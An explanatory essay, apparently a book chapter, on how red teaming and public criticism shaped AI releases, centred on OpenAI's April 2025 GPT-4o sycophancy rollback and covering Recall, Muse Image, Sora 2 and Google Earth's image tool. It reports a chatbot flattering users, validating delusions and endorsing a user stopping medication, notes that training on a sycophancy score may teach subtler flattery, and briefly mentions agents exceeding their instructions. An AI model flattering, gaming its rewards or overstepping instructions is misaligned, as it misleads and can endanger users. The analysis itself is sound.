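A red team needs to know the product well without adopting its developers' assumptions. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* describes this as a balance between "institutional capture and institutional irrelevance". Testers who know too little don't know where to start, but those who know too much may keep looking for familiar failures. Insiders were better placed to find Microsoft's outdated video program, while the public at DEF CON was better placed to find failures in ordinary conversation.

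A company can use both kinds of tester, giving one group the code and design documents and the other only what a customer would see, and then compare their findings. If the second group finds serious faults that the first missed, the insiders have probably become too used to the product. If the second group finds nothing, the product may be sound, or the outsiders may have known too little.

Evaluators can also know a product well without depending on the people who want to launch it. METR's evaluators, for example, work inside Anthropic but can still publish conclusions that the company dislikes. But evaluators who share an office with developers for months may begin to think like them, so it probably makes sense to bring in new people occasionally.

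## Why did OpenAI withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered people too much. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers felt that something was wrong, but its measurements looked good and the users who tried the update liked it.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. Suppose a customer shows the mail assistant a furious resignation letter and asks whether to send it. A sycophantic assistant praises the customer's courage, while a merely friendly one can sympathise and still suggest waiting until morning. The customer is not attacking the product, so defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection would not help.

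OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects reported examples. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. In another, ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

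### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. Instructions affect a model's answers less than further training does, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes, so this was only a stopgap. On Monday, April 28, the company started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users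 would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, report that staff called the April version HH and the restored late-March version GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

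The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not show how common such crises are, or how many of them ChatGPT caused. But the rollback did not solve the wider problem, because ChatGPT continued to agree excessively with some users through the spring and summer.

### How a new reward can favor flattery

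OpenAI prepares a model for ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

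In an invented example of how this can happen, a user asks whether to put their savings into the soggy cereal café. A frank answer warns that few people would pay for soggy cereal, and a flattering one calls the plan bold. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The signal based on user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9, because people enjoy praise. Suppose a second new signal happens to give the same scores as the ratings signal.

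| Signals and their weights | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary 80%, user ratings 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Primary 80%, second new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Primary 60%, both new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The last row comes from 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 for the frank answer and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the flattering one. The frank answer still wins if engineers add only one of the new signals, but the flattering answer wins when they add both, even though the primary signal still scores the frank one higher. With these scores, the flattering answer wins once the new signals have more than a third of the total weight. The final difference is only 0.04, but training repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so a small, consistent difference can teach the model to flatter users regularly.

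OpenAI did not publish the actual weights it gave its reward signals, and some of its other changes may not have involved rewards. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing the update with one change removed at a time. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The other accounts attribute the problem more to user feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the rollback, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating HH similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. User ratings are therefore the best-supported cause, but it is still unclear how much the other changes contributed.

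### What each check showed

OpenAI had four main ways of checking an update before launch. The first was *offline tests*, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. They covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. OpenAI later admitted these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model, in what it called "vibe checks". Some said the update felt slightly off. The company says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

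Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI has an interest in making the warning sound vague, and employees may remember it as clearer than it was. If the employees are right, OpenAI's main failure was overruling testers who had correctly identified the problem.

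OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might cause. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, so this routine update probably didn't get any. A red team playing ordinary users, as Microsoft's did when it imitated people in distress, could well have noticed the update's flattery.

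Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests with a small number of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used ChatGPT. HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

This A/B test result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had also used ratings to train the model. If a model has learned to get thumbs-ups through flattery, a test that counts thumbs-ups will make the flattery look like an improvement, even if the answers are no better.

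None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the risk was well known. A researcher had described it in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but had not yet added that work to its launch process.

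OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update that had tested well because some experts disliked how it felt. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the expert checks.

OpenAI could have investigated the testers' complaint before deciding whether to release the update. For example, staff could have described 50 bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each pointed out the problems. That would have taken little time and given the testers a number to compare with the A/B results. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, though, and a company would release very little if it cancelled every update a tester disliked.

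### The promised reforms

OpenAI's two statements contained a long list of promises. The main ones were to:

- treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and false statements as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other tests;
- give more weight to expert spot checks;
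- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- revise how training uses feedback, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction;
- let users choose among several personalities, and explore ways for the public to influence ChatGPT's default behaviour.

OpenAI had a sycophancy test by August 2025. For GPT-5's system card, OpenAI scored answers to conversations resembling real use, where lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training to teach the models to flatter less.

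Later system cards give less information about sycophancy. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance but gives no separate score for sycophancy. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT's default models, doesn't list a sycophancy test in its contents either. OpenAI may still run one internally, but customers can't use these cards to check whether the improvement has lasted. OpenAI introduced a set of emotional reliance tests in October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. These tests are useful, but they can miss sycophancy because a model can flatter someone's business plan without making that person dependent on the model.

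OpenAI's handling of its Astra models is better evidence that behaviour can now block a release. The company introduced alignment tests that these models had to pass before employees could use them widely, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions mainly concerned agents exceeding their instructions, so they do not show that excessive flattery alone would stop a launch.

The August 2026 update was a harder test of the promise. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's self-harm rules, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy between the two results after launch.

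This resembles the April 2025 decision, since OpenAI again gave favourable results from real use more weight than a warning. But the evidence for launching was better this time, because OpenAI was looking for bad answers instead of asking whether users liked the answers. It also published the unfavourable result. Still, dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, and a limited trial could easily miss an increase in them. Resolving the disagreement before the launch would have been safer.

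OpenAI partly kept its promise to communicate about updates. Its *Model Release Notes* now describe even small changes in tone. In June 2025 the company announced there that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini less than a week after its release, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The next day's note on a voice update listed known limitations, such as unintended sounds resembling adverts or background music.

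Other notes were late or incomplete. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of a model's thinking-time settings deliberately and a third by accident, but did not mention this in the notes until February 4. In May 2026, an OpenAI research lead said an update to GPT-5.5 Instant had made the model less sycophantic, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. The official note covered style and formatting but not sycophancy or any remaining behavioural limitations.

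Users can now choose ChatGPT's style and adjust traits such as warmth, and OpenAI used public input when it revised the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI did not mention an opt-in alpha phase in its release notes from mid-May 2025 to August 2026, but it had promised one only "in some cases". Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI now gives expert spot checks more weight.

### Has ChatGPT become less sycophantic?

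GPT-5 was probably much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. In early tests, OpenAI found that sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These tests are stronger evidence than the offline scores because they used real conversations.

Both results still depend on how OpenAI recognises sycophancy, and the company had trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an analysis of the system card, warns that such training may eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term. To detect flattery that people don't notice, OpenAI would need tests that differ from the score it uses in training.

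Outside researchers also found improvements, though they were studying mental health, not sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave advice more specific to the user's condition. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

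Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether ChatGPT has become less sycophantic. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that Reddit users disagreed, but the writer's own five tests did not support the claim that it was as bad as ever. A Stanford study found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of large language models disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. The models' tendency to agree with users, however, had grown stronger, Gubailovsky reports in the Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. That finding concerns language models in general, so it does not show that ChatGPT has become worse, but it gives less reason to assume that the problem will fade as models improve.

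One overall score for sycophancy isn't enough, because the rate can vary widely by topic. OpenAI's rival Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. Anthropic judged sycophancy by whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. If OpenAI published figures by topic for each ChatGPT update, readers could see whether the flattery persists in the conversations where it is likely to do the most harm.

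OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep ChatGPT agreeable. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This doesn't prove that the company relaxed its standards, but the pressure to bring people back every day had also favored HH.

### Ratings and criticism

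User ratings helped cause the fault that user criticism exposed. A rating is a click on one answer, usually without a reason, and is easy to use in training because a computer can treat it as a number. Criticism takes more effort to interpret, but it can describe a pattern and explain what is wrong with it.

The people giving the feedback also differed. Someone rating an answer that flatters them may not know that the praise is undeserved. A stranger who sees the same conversation online can judge it more calmly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that critics of the April update included users, AI experts and former executives.

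Collecting ratings over a longer period might not solve the problem. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but if it measured satisfaction by how often people returned, HH would have scored well. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but frequent use is still poor evidence that a chatbot is good for someone.

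Criticism can also mislead a company, because the people who complain loudest may not represent other users. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o later in 2025, some users protested. A company should treat a complaint much like a red-team finding, by reproducing the behaviour and measuring how often it happens before deciding what to change.

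## When has public feedback changed an AI release?

User complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 ChatGPT update within days. Outsiders, including people who had never used the products, have also prompted changes to other AI releases.

Security researchers objected to Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so users can search for anything they have seen. Actors and privacy groups objected to Muse Image, Meta's image generator, because it could put strangers from Instagram into new pictures. Film studios, talent agencies and actors had similar complaints about Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. A Google Earth tool that makes AI pictures from satellite images alarmed investigators who use those images to check the news. ChatGPT users wanted an old model back.

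| Release | Who objected, and how | Their evidence | What changed | Time to first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, announced May 2024 | Security researchers, in public | A working tool that read the saved data | Off by default, launch postponed, storage redesigned | 18 days |
| Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts, 2024 | The advocacy group NOYB, through complaints to regulators | Legal arguments | Meta paused, then went ahead with an opt-out | About a week |
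| GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o, August 2025 | Attached users, on social media | Their own experience | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users | 1 day |
| Sora 2's use of copyrighted characters, September 2025 | Studios and agencies, in public and in private talks | Videos of their characters | OpenAI promised rights holders more control | 3 days |
| Sora 2's use of real people, September 2025 | The actor Bryan Cranston, through his union | Videos of himself | Stronger safeguards | Within 3 weeks |
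| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | Attached users, on social media | Their own experience | Nothing | None |
| Muse Image's tagging feature, July 2026 | Users, privacy groups, a talent agency and the actors' union, mostly in public | The feature's default setting | Meta removed the feature | 3 days |
| Google Earth's image tool, July 2026 | Investigators and researchers, in public posts and the press | Fake satellite images | Google withdrew the tool | 1 day |

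The quickest changes were also the easiest to make. Google and Meta each only had to switch off one feature, and OpenAI only had to offer a model it already had. Microsoft announced its first changes to Recall in under three weeks but took almost a year to rebuild and release it.

### Faults that a red team could have found

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, and planned to offer a preview on new PCs from June 18. Recall kept its pictures of the screen on the user's own computer and sent none to Microsoft. But those pictures could show private messages, medical results and bank balances, so an intruder who could read Recall's files would get a large record of someone's private life at once.

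Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, wrote a program that extracted data from Microsoft's Recall. "There is no rocket science behind all this," he said, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns*. Directions on Microsoft (2024) reported that Recall had received little or no outside testing because Microsoft wanted a launch-day surprise.

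On June 7 Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless users turned it on. They would also have to sign in with Windows Hello, which can recognise a face or fingerprint, before searching their history. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) adds that the company had encrypted the search index, the database that Recall uses to find things in the pictures. Six days later Microsoft postponed the general preview and decided to release Recall first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who try unfinished versions of Windows.

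Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes further changes in the redesign. Recall decrypts its screenshots only inside an isolated part of the computer's memory, which even an administrator cannot read. The user's permission expires after a time, so malicious software can't wait for one sign-in and then keep reading. A filter tries to leave out passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers, and users can remove Recall altogether.

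This time Microsoft's own security team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, and an outside company ran a separate test. Microsoft released the new version to Insiders in November 2024 and to the general public in April 2025, according to a timeline by Vivian Voss. A red team could have found the original flaw, since one researcher found it with basic methods before the product was on sale. Microsoft's red team had years of experience in application security, so the problem was probably the secrecy and the schedule rather than a lack of skill.

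Sora 2's use of real people was also a technical fault. OpenAI's policy had required a person's permission from the start before the product copied their face or voice. In *Association of Talent Agents, United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency also Join*, a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI expressed regret that some videos had used his likeness without consent and said it had strengthened its safeguards. A red team could have tested this by requesting videos of a few hundred famous people who had not given permission, but it might still have missed a fault that appears only rarely.

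Google Earth's tool is a harder case because the danger of its pictures came mainly from their source. Google launched it on July 30, 2026, as a way to visualise history and plan property developments. Users could zoom in on a real place and have Google's Nano Banana 2 model build a picture from the satellite, aerial and 3D data. The next day, journalists at the news agency AFP used it to fabricate images of an explosion in Paris, a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). A photo caption in Combs (2026), *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*, describes how Henk van Ess, an expert on online research, added a nuclear reactor that does not exist.

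A red team could have made the same pictures in an afternoon, but it might have passed many of them if its instructions were to judge each picture by itself. Asking an image generator for a flooded town is harmless, and people could already make such pictures elsewhere. But the same flood in what looks like a Google Earth screenshot seems to be evidence that it happened, because, as van Ess wrote, "Google spent 20 years building the reference the world checks against."

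Google had some safeguards. Its rules banned misinformation, the pictures carried an invisible watermark, and other Google Earth users could not see them, according to a Google statement quoted in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026). These safeguards do little about screenshots on social media, because most people who see one will never check it for a watermark. A red team that tested how the pictures would spread, as well as what they showed, would have had a good chance of noticing this.

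### When the default is the problem

Meta launched Muse Image on July 7, 2026. One feature let a user type the name of any adult's public Instagram account and make a new picture from that person's photos. The feature was *opt-out*, meaning it included people unless they found a setting and refused.

Suppose someone names a former classmate's account and asks for a cheerful picture of her at a party. The picture contains no violence or nudity and doesn't defame her, so a tester who scores the output will pass it. The classmate may still object because nobody asked her. She may also never find out, since Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness.

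Meta mostly defended the tool's outputs, telling reporters that it had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Public Citizen's *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy* complained instead that people had to go through several layers of settings to opt out, and that pictures others had already made would remain afterwards. PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026) reported that some people who looked for the setting on launch day could not find it. Even a perfect output filter would not have solved these problems. The law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) points out that the technology was not especially new.

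On July 9, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. It demanded a "clear and conspicuous opt-in", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Creative Artists Agency, which represents film stars, contacted Meta directly. On the afternoon of July 10, about 77 hours after publishing its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta added a note to it saying that the feature "missed the mark" and is no longer available.

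A red team in the narrow sense would not have foreseen this objection, because there was no bad output to find. A team with a wider remit could have listed everyone the feature affects and checked whether each person had agreed to it, would know about it, and could undo it. It would then have found that none of these was true of the classmate.

Meta also had warnings, including SAG-AFTRA's fight over likenesses in Sora 2 nine months earlier. Another came in late June 2026, when the outdoor retailer REI discovered that Meta had enrolled its advertising account in an AI tool without its knowledge, and that the tool had deformed a bicycle in one of its adverts. The advert ran for about a week before REI noticed, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* (2026). An output test could catch a technical fault like the deformed bicycle, but not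 Meta's choice to enrol the account automatically.

The tagging feature was probably a deliberate choice too. Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026) reported that Meta had excluded private accounts and those of people under 18, so somebody at Meta had thought about whose photos to leave out. If managers had already considered consent and settled on an opt-out, a red-team report raising the same issue might not have changed their minds.

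OpenAI's treatment of copyrighted characters in Sora 2 also involved a default. The day before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that studios would have to opt out to keep Sora from using their characters. Users were soon making videos of famous cartoon figures. On October 3, 2025, three days after the launch, Sam Altman promised rights holders more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule that already applied to living people's likenesses. He also proposed sharing revenue with them.

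Studios' objections to an opt-out were predictable without a red team, and OpenAI's lawyers surely expected them. The company's rules on real people had a less obvious gap because they relied on people opting in, which the dead cannot do. Later that month, OpenAI stopped Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. A tester acting as a mischievous user could have found that problem quickly.

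### Bringing back GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were upset. Some had built their work around the way GPT-4o responded, and others missed its warm tone or felt they had lost a companion. Altman announced the next day that paying users would be able to choose GPT-4o again. Within a week it was back on their menu, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

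These users were asking for a more sycophantic model back, and some disliked GPT-5 because it flattered them less. Public feedback can therefore push a company away from safety as well as towards it.

Testing GPT-5's answers could not have revealed how much people would miss GPT-4o, because the harm came from removing the older model. A red team that included regular users might have predicted the reaction. OpenAI could also have avoided most of the trouble by keeping GPT-4o available for a few months and tracking who still chose it. That would have slowed the move to a better-behaved model, but restoring GPT-4o did too.

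### Protests that changed little

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. That gave users fifteen days, which is not clearly "plenty of notice". Users attached to the model protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its schedule.

OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so that share could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because it covered all users, while OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying ones.

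OpenAI also had better alternatives by then. It said the August complaints had shaped the personality of its later models and led it to give users more ways to adjust ChatGPT's style. The first protest may have weakened the second, because some people who had wanted a warmer ChatGPT had already got one and moved on.

Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts shows how a successful protest can have only a temporary effect. In June 2024 the advocacy group NOYB complained to data protection authorities in several countries. Ireland's authority asked Meta to delay the plan, and Meta put off launching its Meta AI models in Europe, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024).

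Meta went ahead the following year. *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), describes a plan that covered all publicly visible user data and let people opt out. The complaints had looked like a success in 2024. They delayed the plan for Europeans by about a year and drew some attention from regulators, but it still included anyone who didn't opt out.

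Hagenah had less success with his second report on Recall. In March 2026 he told Microsoft privately that he could still obtain content after Recall had decrypted it for the user. He wrote that "the vault door is titanium" but "the wall next to it is drywall." iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reported that Microsoft closed the case four weeks later without treating it as a vulnerability.

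Microsoft reasonably pointed out that the method requires access to the computer as the signed-in user, and that an attacker with that access can already see a great deal. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, also pointed to the limits on how long a sign-in lasts, according to PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*. But few other programs keep as complete a record in one place as Recall does, so the same break-in gives a thief more information.

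Several differences between the two reports could explain the results. The first concerned a worse flaw and became public days before a launch that Microsoft could still postpone. The second went to a review team nearly a year after the redesigned product went on sale. If timing and publicity mattered as much as severity, researchers have a reason to publish early, although doing so also gives criminals more information they can exploit.

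Other protests don't identify a specific problem for a company to fix. *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the reaction when Bluesky, a social network whose users tend to dislike AI, announced an AI app called Attie in March 2026. One user replied, "Cool! How do we block it?" Attie was already a separate app, so people who disliked it could choose not to install it. Muse's critics had a stronger position because avoiding Muse did not keep their photos out of it.

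### Feedback or legal risk?

Companies like to credit customer feedback when they change course because it sounds better than admitting legal concerns, so Meta's explanation is weak evidence on its own.

Meta faced several legal risks. Four US states were already suing over its data practices, Tubefilter reported. An Illinois law requires companies to get explicit consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans. In 2022 Meta had withdrawn some photo filters and avatars because of similar legal risks, and promised an opt-in version, according to Biometric Update's *Meta temporarily cuts photo filters to sidestep biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

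However, those risks already existed when Meta launched the feature on July 7. The main change over the next three days was the protest. Shortly before the reversal, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was getting a lot of feedback and considering its next steps. The protest probably caused the withdrawal, though perhaps partly by making a lawsuit look more likely. The actors' union and CAA both had the money and the lawyers to bring one.

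The withdrawal didn't settle the wider dispute. Quartz (2026) reported that Muse Image itself kept running in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. In August about 40 organisations, including SAG-AFTRA and the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the underlying problem was unresolved. In their letter, Public Citizen's *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection* (2026), they asked Meta to get clear consent before it collects biometric information, and raised new concerns about smart glasses that record bystanders. In September, too late to explain the July decision, the law firm Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026) announced a class action accusing Meta of using people's Facebook and Instagram images to develop facial recognition and generative AI without permission.

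Google's statement gave a different reason for withdrawing the tool. The company had seen people sharing pictures that appeared to break its rules, and it wanted stronger safeguards before bringing the tool back. Some of those pictures may well have come from critics demonstrating the danger, in which case members of the public had done the testing a red team would do. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) notes that new European rules on labelling AI content were due to take effect two days later. Those rules are a poor explanation for the withdrawal, because Google was already watermarking the pictures.

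The best evidence that criticism influenced Recall is how closely Microsoft's fixes matched it. After researchers showed that the data was easy to read, Microsoft encrypted the index and moved decryption into protected memory. If the company had wanted only to calm the public, it could have stopped at switching Recall off by default. Political pressure probably affected the timing, though. Microsoft postponed the preview on June 13, the day its president, Brad Smith, testified to a congressional committee about the company's security failures.

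Legal risk is most likely to have been decisive in OpenAI's policy change on characters in Sora 2. Disney and Universal had sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, so OpenAI knew that studios might sue. Altman credited feedback from users and rights holders, but a complaint from a rights holder is also a warning of a lawsuit, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI was responding to the feedback or to the legal risk.

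The return of GPT-4o is the clearest case of feedback causing a change, because OpenAI had no obvious legal reason to restore the model. If anything, legal risk was a reason not to. Later that August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o, and more families sued in November. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to listen, since many of the people complaining paid for ChatGPT and could cancel. Low use and the lawsuits both gave OpenAI reason to retire the model in February.

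### Should companies learn from public release?

The case for releasing early is that some problems appear only when many people use a product for their own purposes. Suppose the mail assistant has a fault that harms someone once in 100,000 uses. If 300 volunteers each use it ten times a day in a pilot, the fault has only about a 19% chance of appearing in the first week. If a million customers use it just as often, the fault will appear almost immediately, but it will also harm about 100 people on the first day.

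Early release can reveal benefits too. Google said that professionals who work with maps had found a range of uses for its image tool in the short time it was available. Microsoft argued in June 2024 that a preview of Recall would let customers decide whether to try it early and let the company learn from how they used it. A company that waits until it has ruled out every problem may never release anything, and its testers will have to guess what customers want.

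The argument against this approach is that the public bears any harm from the test, often without having agreed to it. Withdrawing a feature doesn't remove what people have already made with it. PPC Land noted that Meta did not disclose how many pictures users had created in those three days or how many accounts they had drawn on, so nobody outside the company can say how much harm was done. Ross Burley of the Centre for Information Resilience, which had called for Google to reverse its decision, warned that trust in satellite images took decades to build and "could be irrevocably damaged overnight".

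The usual compromise is a staged release, which limits the number of users but not the number of people they can affect. Sora 2 was available only by invitation when it copied Cranston's likeness. He had not joined the test, but a single invited user was enough to involve him. A Windows Insider can accept Recall's risks for themselves, but not for a friend whose private message appears on their screen. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal added a default setting that stops Recall from capturing its windows.

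Companies could have found most of these failures before launch without the public's help. A competent tester could have read Recall's files or faked a satellite picture, and the trouble with Muse's default was plain from a description of the feature. People's attachment to GPT-4o is the best example of a problem that was hard to measure without taking the model away, but OpenAI could have tried removing it for a small group first.

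Early release is therefore easiest to defend when the company has already done the easy tests, the people at risk have agreed to take part, and the company can undo any harm. The Recall preview for Insiders came fairly close to meeting these conditions, because it was optional and users could delete their pictures, though their friends had no say. Meta released Muse's tagging feature without the agreement of the people at risk, and it could not take back pictures that people had already shared. Meta would have learned much of what it wanted to know about how people used the feature from an opt-in version, limited at first to volunteers who agreed to appear in one another's pictures.
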